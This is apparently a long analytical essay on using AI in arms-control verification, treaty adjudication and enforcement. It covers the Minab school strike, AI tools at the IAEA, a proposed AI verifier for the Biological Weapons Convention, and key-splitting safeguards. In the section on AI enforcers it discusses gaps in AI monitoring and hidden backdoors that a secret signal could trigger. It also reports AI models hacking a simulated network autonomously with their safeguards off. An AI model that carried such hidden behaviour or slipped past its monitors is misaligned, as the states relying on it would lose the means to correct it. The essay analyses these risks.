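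Human reviewers will not necessarily catch errors. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each alert can handle 96 in an eight-hour day. If the number of alerts rises tenfold and the bank hires nobody, the reviewer has 30 seconds for each. When 99.8 per cent of alerts are false, a reviewer who dismisses every alert unread will be right 998 times in 1,000, and the bank's ordinary statistics will barely show the problem. Managers can test reviewers by adding known breaches to the queue and counting how many they catch.

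Most of the gates in an AI treaty, such as customs checks and training licences, would not need a decision within 10 seconds. Reviewers are more likely to fall behind when AI agents place thousands of orders and change thousands of settings, or when governments expect an attack.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in the Iranian town of Minab. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. The causes remain in dispute, but the case shows what can go wrong when targeting is fast and relies on old information.

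Officials told Bloomberg that an internal Pentagon review found that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI contributed to a strike on an Iranian school. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration, summarises Bloomberg's report. The headline goes further than the findings, which list AI as one cause among several. The Pentagon has not released the review, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight it gives each cause.

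The AI system is the American military's Maven. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026), an earlier legal analysis, treats the strike as a failure of intelligence. That view is compatible with the reported findings, since software can process an outdated record as designed and officers can still rely too much on the result.

Speed may have made the outdated information more dangerous. Erfan writes that the military relied on AI for work that used to take analysts hours. We don't know whether an analyst with those hours would have noticed the school, but no one could have discovered it through a quick approval based on the same outdated file.

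American commanders have since tightened their procedures and expanded the use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). AI could help by comparing each target with recent images to detect whether a building's use has changed. But Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Civilian harm rose after AI targeting was introduced, though this does not prove that AI caused the increase.

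Under the blocking rule, a strike requires much stronger evidence than holding a payment. A bank can release a wrongly held payment the next day, so L_f is usually modest and a weak suspicion can justify a short delay. A wrong strike kills people, so L_f is enormous. A treaty that allowed force against a suspected data centre would need the same standard of evidence as a strike, and its second check would have to use newer evidence than the first or evidence of a different kind.

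## AI as inspector, judge and enforcer between states

A bank's screening software can hold up a payment, but people set the rules and decide what happens to a customer who breaks them. Between states, AI could sort evidence for human inspectors, as it already does in nuclear monitoring. It could also be given more authority than the bank's software has, either to rule on whether a state has broken an agreement or to control the means of punishing one that has. In the running example, an AI inspector would pick the secret hall out of thousands of images, an AI judge would declare the state in breach, and an AI enforcer would force the hall to close. People would find it harder to correct the AI's mistakes as its authority increased.

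### Sorting evidence for inspectors

The IAEA already uses AI to pick out relevant public information and review surveillance footage, according to its *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), which summarizes a workshop with 30 outside experts. The summary adds that AI cannot replace the agency's analysts and inspectors "nor recommend safeguards conclusions". One reason is that language models sometimes give plausible but false answers, a problem the experts regarded as unavoidable for now. They suggested small models built for single tasks, which are easier to understand and sometimes more accurate.

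Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues (2026), in *FatCat*, expect the growing volume of surveillance data to keep straining the IAEA's resources. The agency's fundraising plan, *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification*, includes AI tools for analysing data.

Inspectors from Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, review thousands of hours of video to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material between their visits. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) describes a tool that the inspectors train to mark the periods when something relevant may have happened. They report that it cut the number of events needing close manual review from 700 in six months to 11. The inspectors still decide what the footage shows.

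The tool is safe only if it was right to set aside the other 689 events. The Joint Research Centre says the tool still spots everything that matters, but gives no miss rate. The bank tests are a reason for caution, because language models there were less reliable at dismissing alerts than at raising them. Inspectors could estimate the miss rate by watching a random sample of what the tool sets aside. That estimate would be a poor guide to how the tool would perform against a state that had studied it and learned to move material in ways it ignores.

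Human control also helps the agency defend its findings. In November 2025 its head, Rafael Grossi, rejected suggestions that AI had influenced its conclusions about Iran, whose nuclear sites had been attacked that June. Iran International's *IAEA chief says Iran still capable of building nuclear weapons* quotes him as saying that "our findings are made by human inspectors". A government that dislikes a finding can blame the software, and the agency can answer that charge well only if its inspectors can explain the finding themselves.

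### The proposed AI system for the Biological Weapons Convention

On 23 September 2025 President Trump promised the UN General Assembly that the United States would help enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The treaty bans the development and possession of biological weapons, and nearly every country has joined it, but it has no routine inspections and no agreed way to check compliance.

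The announcement contained little detail. The topic took up less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech and the White House published no plan, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post by a veteran observer of the treaty's meetings. Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to Fluegel's *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (2025), but by early December Washington had done nothing more about it.

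American officials returned to the subject on 15 December, at a lunchtime event during the treaty's annual meeting in Geneva. The event's flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), lists "What exactly is AI?" among the questions for discussion. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", a much weaker aim than Trump's. Most of the uses he listed were less ambitious, such as helping governments fill in their annual reports, flagging worrying research and screening DNA orders. The Trench reports that the speakers sidestepped questions about how to establish that AI-assisted verification worked.

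The United States had opposed verification under this treaty for more than two decades. In 2001 it refused to support a draft verification agreement. In 2009 the Obama administration declined to revive the talks, arguing that a binding agreement "would not achieve meaningful verification or greater security", as Tucker reports in *Seeking Biosecurity Without Verification*.

That argument has some force, because the treaty's central rule depends on purpose. It prohibits any relevant material or technology unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) calls this rule key to understanding how anyone might verify compliance. The same equipment can produce a medicine or a weapon, so even a complete list of a laboratory's equipment would not show which the laboratory intends to make.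 Fluegel reports that some experts increasingly doubt that true verification is possible. AI could detect an odd purchase, but somebody would still have to visit the laboratory and question the staff. Software can enforce a limit on compute more easily, because that limit depends on a quantity.

AI also lacks data. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI cannot create a verification system that the treaty's members have not agreed to, although it could help them use the information they already exchange. Members are supposed to report each year on relevant laboratories and activities. In the latest count, 113 did so, but 74 of them restricted access to their reports. A system trained on the 39 public reports would have the most data on the countries that disclose most, and would probably flag them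 more often than countries with something to hide.

Georgetown Security Studies Review proposes a one-year voluntary trial that uses only public information and reports already available to the system. The AI might flag, for example, that a busy laboratory had abruptly stopped publishing. A human analyst would review the flag, and the country concerned would receive the reasons and have time to reply in writing before any formal consultation. The trial would measure whether reports became more complete and whether questions were answered. It would not show whether AI can find a secret weapons programme, because nobody would know how many it had missed.

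Talks on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) have moved slowly. In February 2026 members broadly agreed that the 2027 review conference should set up a group on compliance and verification. The United States wanted verification to cover only the articles on banning and destroying weapons, while many others wanted a wider scope. In August American delegates questioned the words "legally-binding", according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Delegates had by then settled 93.5 per cent of the text, at least informally, but any member can block the rest. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reported that only five negotiating days remained. The final session is due to open on 7 December 2026. Even if the talks succeed, they would only lead to a group that discusses verification, so an AI inspector would have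 no agreed powers for years.

### A judge in a sealed computer

An AI that ruled on compliance could have one advantage over a human judge, because its operators can erase what it has learned. Suppose a rival accuses the state in the running example based on an informant's report, and the state replies that its chips serve hospitals. The rival can't publish the report without exposing the informant, and the state won't hand over its computing records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers AI auditors for such confidential work because they could design new tests as they went along, as human auditors can, and someone could then wipe the AI auditors' memory.

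*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) proposes using a capable language model as a trusted third party. Cryptography already lets two people find out who is richer without revealing their wealth, but it needs the question in exact mathematical form, while a language model can take it in ordinary words. The parties agree on the model and its permitted answers, such as "first" or "second", and the system keeps nothing after it answers.

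Applied to the dispute over the hall, the procedure might work like this:

1. Both governments approve the model, its instructions and the permitted verdicts: "breach", "no breach" and "cannot tell".
2. Each government encrypts its evidence so that only the sealed computer can read it.
3. The model compares the evidence with the treaty.
4. The computer releases the verdict with a signed record of how it was produced, and erases everything else.

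*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) shows how the record could reveal tampering without revealing the evidence. The sealed computer hashes the inputs and the output and signs the result. With four parties, let L_A, L_B, L_C and L_D be the hashes of each party's question and answer. The computer combines them in pairs and signs only

root = Hash(Hash(L_A, L_B), Hash(L_C, L_D)).

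Party C receives L_C, L_D and the combined hash of the first pair. It can recalculate the root and compare it with the signed one, but it cannot work out what the others submitted. Each time the number of parties doubles, a party needs only one more hash, so ten hashes would be enough for 1,024 parties.

*Verification Across Intellectual Property Boundaries* describes an older protocol with a similar aim, in which a customer checks a supplier's program without seeing its secret code. A checking system that the customer trusts runs on the supplier's premises and signs its verdict, while the supplier controls every connection to the outside. The random numbers in the signature could still carry hidden information, so the checker has to commit to them before it sees the program, much as both sides do in the Glass Perimeter's gateway.

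The same kind of sealed computer could help governments negotiate. In ordinary talks, a government that admits it would accept a six-month pause weakens its position. If both sides instead told a model their real limits, the model could report whether a deal was possible and nothing else. Even that answer would reveal something, because a government that entered its true limit and got "no deal" would learn that the other side's limit was beyond its own. If it could try again with false limits, each answer could halve the range in which the other side's limit might lie, and ten answers would narrow it about a thousandfold, so the parties would have to restrict the number of attempts.

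In a dispute over compliance, the signed record would prove which model had judged which files, but not that the files were genuine. The judge would still need evidence from taps and sensors that the accused state could not alter. Both sides would also have to trust the hardware, which is already a problem for chip locks.

Secrecy also conflicts with fairness. Georgetown Security Studies Review expects governments to reject "black box" judgments of their compliance and calls for every concern to come with reasons. But explaining why the model rated an informant as credible might reveal who the informant is. Governments might accept a verdict without reasons on a narrow question, such as whether a training run had passed 10²⁴ FLOP. They would find it much harder to accept one on whether a research project would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence, because the two sides disagree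 about the reasoning itself.

Governments might also disagree about which model to use. If two governments each supplied their own, and both models had to find a breach for it to count, either government could supply one that always answered "no breach". That would give it a veto, like a permanent member of the UN Security Council. Scher and Thiergart think an AI evaluator that both sides trusted would be very useful, but that it depends on favourable developments in the technology. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says it is unclear when AI agents will be capable and reliable enough.

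### Why rivals might arm an AI

A verdict has no effect unless someone enforces it, and a treaty-following agent would restrain only the government that used it. Some writers on AI go much further and suggest that rival states give an AI system control of weapons so that it could punish any state that broke their agreement. They present the idea as speculative, but it rests on an established explanation of why wars happen.

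The political scientist James Fearon argued that there is almost always a deal that both sides would prefer to war, because war is costly. Let p be the chance that state A would win, and let c_A and c_B be the costs of war to A and B as shares of what is at stake. Any deal that gives A a share x is better for both sides if

p − c_A < x < p + c_B.

If state A has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war, and each side's losses from fighting would equal 10 per cent of the value in dispute, both sides should prefer any deal that gives A between 60 and 80 per cent of that value. States sometimes fight anyway, partly because they hide or exaggerate their strength, so neither knows which deals the other would accept.

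Another reason, which Robert Powell developed further, is that states cannot bind themselves to keep their promises. Suppose B is growing, and A's chance of winning a war will soon fall to 40 per cent. B will then have no reason to leave A more than 50 per cent. War now is worth 60 per cent to A, so A may attack before B grows stronger. B would gladly promise to leave A 65 per cent for ever, but nobody could hold B to that once it was stronger. The danger of war between a rising power and a declining one is often called the Thucydides trap, after the historian of the war between Athens and Sparta.

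Within a country, courts and police solve this problem by enforcing contracts. The American states created an authority above themselves by giving a federal government control of military force. Rival great powers have never trusted any institution that much. Supporters of an AI enforcer think these powers might trust an AI, because it could examine both sides' secrets safely and follow the same rules indefinitely. If AI systems could work out a deal enforced this way and leaders trusted the systems, both sides would be better off accepting it.

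### Whether the enforcer would be reliable

The strongest part of the argument is the claim that a better deal than war exists. The claim fails if a government values its rival's losses for their own sake, but supporters consider that case contrived. They argue that even governments with completely opposed goals should prefer a lottery weighted by their strength to a fight that harms them both.

The claim that an AI would follow its rules indefinitely is much weaker. Engineers can read every number in a model without knowing how it will behave. Anthropic runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. On 3 December 2026 the company's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, said these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. In October the evaluation group METR reported gaps in a leading AI company's monitoring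 of its own agents. Both companies were monitoring models they had built themselves. A state that wanted to cheat would have a strong reason to search for such gaps in an AI enforcer.

Supporters reply that states need only enough verification, not perfect verification. Treaties and legal systems work although nobody can inspect a politician's mind, and the deal has only to be better than the alternative. The strength of this reply depends on what the alternative is. Suppose that the deal gives A 70 per cent, and that A would lose everything if the enforcer failed. If q is the chance of failure and the alternative is worth v, A should accept when

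(1 − q) × 70 > v.

A can accept a failure risk of up to about 14 per cent if the alternative is a war worth 60 per cent, but only about 1.4 per cent if the alternative is an uneasy peace worth 69 per cent. An unreliable enforcer might therefore appeal to governments on the brink of war, but not to those that merely distrust each other.

Two governments could train the enforcer together and keep it in joint custody, but either side's engineers might still plant a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a secret signal. Even a million random tests would almost certainly not include that signal. Supporters answer that large-scale concealment is hard, but this applies better to a hall of 10,000 chips than to a small change in a model. They also say that advanced AI systems could inspect each other. Both governments would then have to trust the inspecting systems, and supporters concede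 that every method of verification needs verifying in turn.

They also expect leaders to grow used to relying on AI, because it will already run much of their armies and economies and could explain why the deal was worth accepting. That might make leaders more willing to agree, but their agreement would be poor evidence that they were right to, because they would be relying on AI's advice about whether to arm AI.

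### A settlement that nobody can undo

Rapid progress in AI could make a deal more urgent and also harder to reach. If the balance of power can change within months, promises are less reliable, but each side has more to lose without an agreement. Supporters think the higher stakes would push governments to negotiate. A critic replies that a government might start a war instead, because it finds the risk of losing everything intolerable. Powell's reasoning favours the critic until an enforcer exists, since in the example A attacks because it expects to become weaker. Governments would also have a reason to race to gain power before signing, because the terms would reflect how powerful each was at the time. Supporters accept that one side might win outright before anyone had built a trustworthy enforcer.

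They expect small agreements to grow quickly into a permanent settlement. They admit that this settlement could be a bad one, because it would favour whoever held power when it was made. If the AI systems were loyal to leaders personally, the leaders of the major powers could permanently dispossess everyone else. The settlement could leave some matters open, such as how cultures change, but only if the parties wanted it to.

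An expiry date would let later generations correct the terms, but as it approached, A would again have the reason to attack first that the enforcer was meant to remove, because B could expect to demand a larger share once the terms expired. Amendment by mutual consent would be safer and would let the parties fix any mistake that hurt both of them, but a side that benefited from a mistake could refuse to change it.

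## Who controls the gates, and how they could be misused

Every gate gives someone the power to refuse. Suppose the state in the running example is honest and its 10,000 chips serve hospitals, but the rival that issues their licence codes stops sending them to win a trade dispute. The lock would then harm the hospitals even though it worked perfectly. Premise 5 in the case for gates is that the other parties can prevent such misuse by holding whoever runs the gates to the agreed rules.

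Coercion of this kind is one danger. A government could also use the monitoring against dissidents or competitors, a leader or agency could take permanent control of a gate, and an outsider could break into it.

### Cutting a country off

Networks that carry money, goods or information tend to form around a few hubs, because newcomers join the hubs that others already use. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that a state with legal authority over a hub can use it against others. The state can monitor what passes through, which the paper calls the panopticon effect, after a prison design in which one guard can watch every cell. It can also shut others out, which the paper calls the chokepoint effect.

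To cut other countries off from a network, a government needs suitable laws as well as a hub on its territory. The United States could read much of the world's internet traffic because it passes through American companies, but it rarely used those companies to cut other countries off. It had few legal means of compelling them to act, and it wanted other governments to keep the internet open.

Swift, the messaging network between banks, has been used in both ways. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a rival system owned by a single New York bank. By 2016, about 11,000 institutions were sending more than 6.5 billion messages a year through Swift, and they had no comparable alternative.

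In 2012 the European Union banned Swift from serving Iranian banks on the EU's sanctions list, after a US Senate committee had backed penalties against Swift. Swift (2012) announced the cut-off on 15 March. This use of a chokepoint helped to produce an arms control agreement, because Iran's negotiators made sanctions relief a priority in the talks on its nuclear programme. Many of the banks returned to Swift in January 2016 under the resulting deal.

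The second cut-off is more troubling because Iran lost part of what it had gained from the agreement while it was still keeping its side. In 2018 the United States left the deal and threatened new penalties, although IAEA inspectors were still reporting that Iran kept to its limits. The EU objected, but Swift suspended some Iranian banks anyway. Swift calls the step "regrettable" and says it acted to protect the stability of the financial system.

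Russia's experience suggests that a seat on an oversight body offers little protection against being cut off. Swift lists the Bank of Russia among the members of a forum where central banks discuss Swift's oversight. But Swift is a Belgian company and must obey EU law, so it disconnected seven Russian banks on 12 March 2022 (Swift, 2022) and others later. Similarly, a state with a vote in an AI treaty's council could lose its supply of chips if the US government ordered Nvidia to stop selling to it.

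The best reply is that using this power weakens it. The National (2022) reported that Iran was trying to connect its banks to SPFS, Russia's alternative to Swift, and Germany's foreign minister called in 2018 for separate European payment channels. A cut-off can also hurt the states that impose it. The EU's first list left out Gazprombank, which is heavily involved in Russia's energy trade, according to DLA Piper (2022).

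For chips, this reply is weak in the short run, because no country can build a substitute for TSMC within a few years. In the long run, however, each misuse gives other states another reason to develop their own chip supply. If they succeed, premise 2 will no longer hold, which would weaken the treaty.

Plan A tries to deter coercion by giving the United States and China a shutdown switch each. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out in its discussion that this balance depends on how much each economy needs its chips. If a mutual shutdown cost the United States 10 per cent of its output and China 4 per cent, China would gain on the United States by triggering one. It could then threaten a shutdown in disputes that have nothing to do with AI.

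### When monitoring outgrows its purpose

Swift's records also gained a use its founders never intended. In 1992 an international anti-money-laundering body asked for access to them. Swift refused, comparing itself to a telephone operator. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the data, and Swift could not easily resist because it kept a copy in Virginia. The programme stayed secret until American journalists revealed it in 2006. Farrell and Newman write that European governments, despite public protests, quietly approved of it as long as Washington shared the results.

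The European Commission later judged the programme an effective tool against terrorism. Wider use of data often begins with a good reason like this, which makes it harder to prevent. Once the data exist, anyone who wants to limit them to their original purpose has to argue against using them to catch terrorists.

In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used United Nations arms inspectors in Iraq as cover for listening to Iraqi military communications. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the reports made that charge much harder to dismiss. Intelligence agencies would be at least as tempted to use data centre inspectors this way, because the inspectors' equipment would sit beside a rival's most valuable software.

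### Bostrom's case for extensive surveillance

The best-known argument for accepting such risks is philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons require scarce materials. If people could have made them from sand in a microwave oven, somebody would have done so, because even one willing person in a million is 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion.

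The hypothesis is that continued progress will at some point make such devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, no authority can reliably stop states, and motives vary so much that a few people will always be willing to cause destruction. Punishment will not deter all of them, so somebody has to stop them beforehand.

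Bostrom illustrates what that might take with a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones that everyone has to wear. AI would interpret the recordings, and officers would respond to suspicious ones. Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true or recommend building the tags now, and he warns that such a system could help a tyranny. Suggested safeguards include requiring permission from several independent parties before the system can operate, and showing each official only the information needed for a decision.

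The reasoning is sound if the black ball exists, but it accepts the risk of government abuse, which has a long record, to guard against an invention that may never come. Governments killed tens of millions of their own people in the twentieth century with much cruder surveillance. A worldwide police state might also be permanent, which would make it a disaster on the same scale as the ones Bostrom wants to prevent. The tags do little to restrain whoever controls the recordings.

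For AI, the argument currently justifies much less than universal surveillance, because it applies to technologies that almost anyone can use. A prohibited training run still takes many expensive chips, so monitors can watch chips instead of people. But if training efficiency keeps tripling each year, in four years one or two chips will do the work of 100 today, and governments will have to choose between monitoring private computers and giving up the limit on training.

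### What Plan A's taps could read

Surveillance becomes a concern sooner under Plan A, because most of the economy is expected to depend on AI systems in monitored data centres. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan's optical taps would give governments plain-text access to what people ask those systems and to the answers.

The plan provides for zero data retention, under which a company keeps no record of a customer's messages, but caps the chips that can offer this to consumers at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Another 100 million could offer a weaker, probabilistic version, and 100 billion would offer neither. If all three groups reached their caps, 99.9 per cent of capacity would have no such protection. The plan also bans further advanced models that people could download and run privately.

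According to the critique, Plan A has elaborate measures to keep governments from leaving the deal but almost none to keep them from dropping the privacy rules. One of the plan's authors replied in the comments that surveillance would be worse under most alternatives, in which fewer companies and countries have frontier AI and the public sees less of how they use it. The author also said Plan A would still work acceptably without the ban on downloadable models and with a much larger private share.

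That concession matters more than the comparison because, if the deal works with far more private computing, governments do not need most of this access to enforce the deal. The treaty could deny them the unneeded access from the start.

Another participant doubts that any such clause would survive. The participant argues that every plan that avoids concentrating power has a nearly identical version that concentrates it in the people carrying out the plan, and that they will prefer that version. Taken literally, this argument would also rule out constitutions and independent courts, which do sometimes restrain governments. The argument is stronger here because two governments would write the rules, and neither would lose anything if the other read its own citizens' messages.

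It is safer to use equipment that cannot read messages than to rely on a promise not to read them. The Glass Perimeter, for example, gives the verifier only hashes and verdicts. But the operator keeps the original traffic, and its government could demand a copy.

### A switch that nobody can take back

The kind of gate proposed in AI treaties doesn't exist yet, so nobody has captured one. The nearest parallel may be the internet's address system, which translates the names of websites into the numbers that computers use. In the 1990s the US government handed the system to ICANN, a private non-profit body in California, but kept an implicit veto through a contract. Farrell and Newman describe the veto as a backstop against other governments, not a tool for everyday interference. In 2005, when the EU seemed ready to support moving the system to an international organisation, the US resisted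 forcefully. It kept the contract until 2016, when it chose to let it lapse. US restraint made the arrangement tolerable, but other countries had no way to end it.

A powerful member can also capture an inspectorate by choosing who leads it. In 2002 the United States persuaded members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to dismiss its director-general, José Bustani, who had been trying to bring Iraq into the organisation. An international tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful 15 months later and awarded Bustani damages, but he had already been replaced.

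Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers how to restrain the leaders of a single American project to build AI as capable as humans. The proposals include:

- a board of technical experts to which Congress gives the legal power to approve or reject decisions such as training a new model;
- risk monitors who are separate from the people managing the risks;
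- a channel for staff dissent that has to resolve each complaint, with a stand-in who represents the complainant anonymously;
- a response plan for an attempt by insiders to seize power.

A treaty body could adopt all of these, but they depend on a board's legal power, which means little against a leader who commands the police and the army. A board that held part of the key would be harder to ignore, because the gate would not operate without that part.

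Plan A guards against capture by having no world regulator that anyone could seize. But *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises the plan for also having no procedure for settling disputes between governments. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on a system that keeps learning while in use. American regulators want a ban, the Chinese disagree, and the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until both accept a ban. The critique contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute rules are supposed to lead to different results than power alone would.

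The plan's author replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design, and that even a loose deal is better than none. That may be true, but it leaves premise 5 unsupported, because other parties cannot hold a gatekeeper to rules that nobody has written.

### One key for many data centres

A gate that controls many systems is worth a great deal to an attacker. Assuming again that each closed data centre loses $10 million a week, someone who stole a key that could stop 30,000 of them could threaten losses of $300 billion a week. The gate therefore has to withstand attackers who can afford to spend billions.

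AI is making cyberattacks easier. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a test on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In April, a model had become the first to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

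GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. These results imply a true success rate of at least 78 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, but only under the conditions of the test. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Britain's cyber security agency nevertheless told organisations to reassess their resilience, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

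People would defend a treaty's gate, but attackers would have months to prepare, and a government with its own model could turn off that model's safeguards.

A machine for signing chip licences is easier to secure than a company network because it is much simpler. Defenders can keep it off the internet and prove parts of its software correct. But many attackers get in through the people and systems around the machine. In 2016, thieves took $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank by taking over the bank's own connection to Swift and sending instructions that looked genuine, without having to break into Swift's central network.

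A stolen signing key can do damage while the thief uses it and again when its owner cancels it. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company whose digital signatures web browsers used to check that a site was genuine. The intruder created more than 500 false certificates, and somebody used one of them to spy on about 300,000 internet users in Iran. Browser makers then stopped accepting DigiNotar's signatures, which disrupted the Dutch government's websites. If someone stole a chip regulator's key, violators could license their own chips until the regulator cancelled the key, and cancelling it could stop lawful chips everywhere.

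### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments distrust restrictions that someone else controls, even a domestic company. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (25 September 2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the American defence department's decision to exclude Anthropic's model Claude from its supply chain. Anthropic had refused to relax contract terms that barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance.

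The law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its use. The two judges in the majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad had also left the department unsure that the model would work when needed. The majority decided that the law does not require a hostile motive and that Anthropic's actions are what matter, whatever its reasons.

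Judge Henderson, dissenting, argued that Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that, on the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce its own contract counts as a risk. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical account from a technology industry association, raises the same concern.

A federal judge in California had ruled the opposite way on 27 August, in a case about a parallel decision under a different law. Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic based on an "empty invocation of national security". She found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to reconsider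 the September decision. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicts that the court probably will, because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

Whichever court is right about the law, the department's position is evidence of how a government may react to a switch it does not control. A code that Beijing could withhold from American data centres would be far more threatening than restrictions that Anthropic, an American company, stated openly in a contract. Unlike Anthropic, Plan A offers the same power over the other side in return, but a defence ministry that wants its systems to work in a war may not regard that as enough.

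### Splitting the key

The parties could divide a signing key so that a stop order takes effect only if several of them approve it. Suppose the parties decide independently, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving a stop and a 10 per cent chance of failing to approve a justified one.

| Approvals needed | Chance of a wrongful stop | Chance that a justified stop fails |
|---|---|---|
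| 1 of 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | Almost zero | 41% |

Requiring three of five parties to agree is better than having a single holder on both counts, while requiring unanimity would let many violators carry on. The choice of parties matters as much as the cryptography, because the benefit disappears if three of the five are allies who always vote together and so are in effect a single holder.

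With expiring licences, a party can stop chips simply by doing nothing. If renewal needs k signatures out of n, then

n − k + 1

parties can stop the chips by withholding theirs. When renewal needs all five signatures, any one party can shut a data centre down. When it needs three, it takes three parties to do so. Plan A's codes are at the dangerous extreme, since a single rival can withhold them.

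Split keys take longer to use, but the parties can do much of the work in advance. ICANN keeps the master key that protects the internet's address system in safes, and at least three of seven appointed outsiders must attend each quarterly ceremony where it is used. In February 2020 a faulty lock on a safe delayed a ceremony by several days. The internet was unaffected because the existing signatures were still valid. Codes that expire within hours, as Forethought's figures for 2040 imply, would run out during a delay that long.

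### What the other safeguards cost

| Safeguard | Main danger it reduces | Main weakness | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split keys | Coercion, capture, theft of one key | Allies may act as one holder | Hours or days per decision, unless parties sign ahead |
| National regulators that check each other | Capture of a world agency | Both governments may want to spy on their own citizens | Little in routine work, no limit in a dispute |
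| Narrow mandate | Wider use of monitoring | New kinds of breach fall outside it | Months or years to amend |
| Expiry dates | Capture, wider use | One holdout can end a useful power | None until renewal |
| Appeal | Coercion, honest mistakes | Relief may come too late | Months, if the gate waits for the result |
| Open designs | Hidden flaws, attack | Attackers can study them too | Longer testing before installation |

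A narrow mandate works best when the equipment enforces it. A treaty can forbid officials to use cargo records against commercial rivals, but they will still have the records. A meter that reports only whether a site has exceeded its limit gives them much less information to misuse. But such a meter cannot help when violators find a method its designers did not foresee.

Expiry dates shift the burden of argument to whoever wants to keep a power. They also let any party whose consent is necessary demand concessions in return. The EU has had to renew its economic sanctions on Russia every six months by unanimous vote, and in January 2025 Hungary held up a renewal until it received assurances about its energy supply. A gate that needed unanimous renewal would invite similar bargaining, possibly from the state it was restraining. Renewal by a majority would reduce that risk.

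Appeals are slow even in a country with well-established courts. The defence department decided to exclude Anthropic on 3 March 2026. The California ruling came 177 days after that decision and the appeals ruling 206 days after it, and the two rulings conflicted. At $10 million a week, a data centre closed for 177 days would lose about $250 million. A treaty could let a suspected site keep operating under close inspection during an appeal, but a violator could then finish its run just by appealing.

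A faster channel for urgent reports would help only a little. Hastings-Woodhouse cites CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence, which in its first year cut the time for a warning to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour. The parties could send evidence to each other that quickly, but they would still need time to agree on what it meant.

Open designs slow only the preparation. Rival governments are unlikely to rely on a lock they cannot examine, and publication also lets independent experts look for flaws. Early publication is more valuable when AI models can find weaknesses quickly, because defenders can repair a design before anyone installs it. After installation, attackers may gain the advantage, especially if the flaw is in the circuits of a million chips.

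These safeguards make premise 5 more plausible for gates that act slowly, because the faster a gate acts against a violator, the less time the other parties have to correct an abuse. If a supplier or customs office wrongly blocks new chips, the buyer's existing data centres keep running, so there is time for several parties to review the decision and for the buyer to appeal. But if a rival wrongly withholds a code, hospitals may lose their systems within hours.

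## Whether states would accept it

The case for gates assumes, as premise 6, that the states whose cooperation is needed will accept them. Governments have not yet concluded a treaty that limits AI development, so the best evidence of what rivals will tolerate comes from arms control.

### Three inspections or seven

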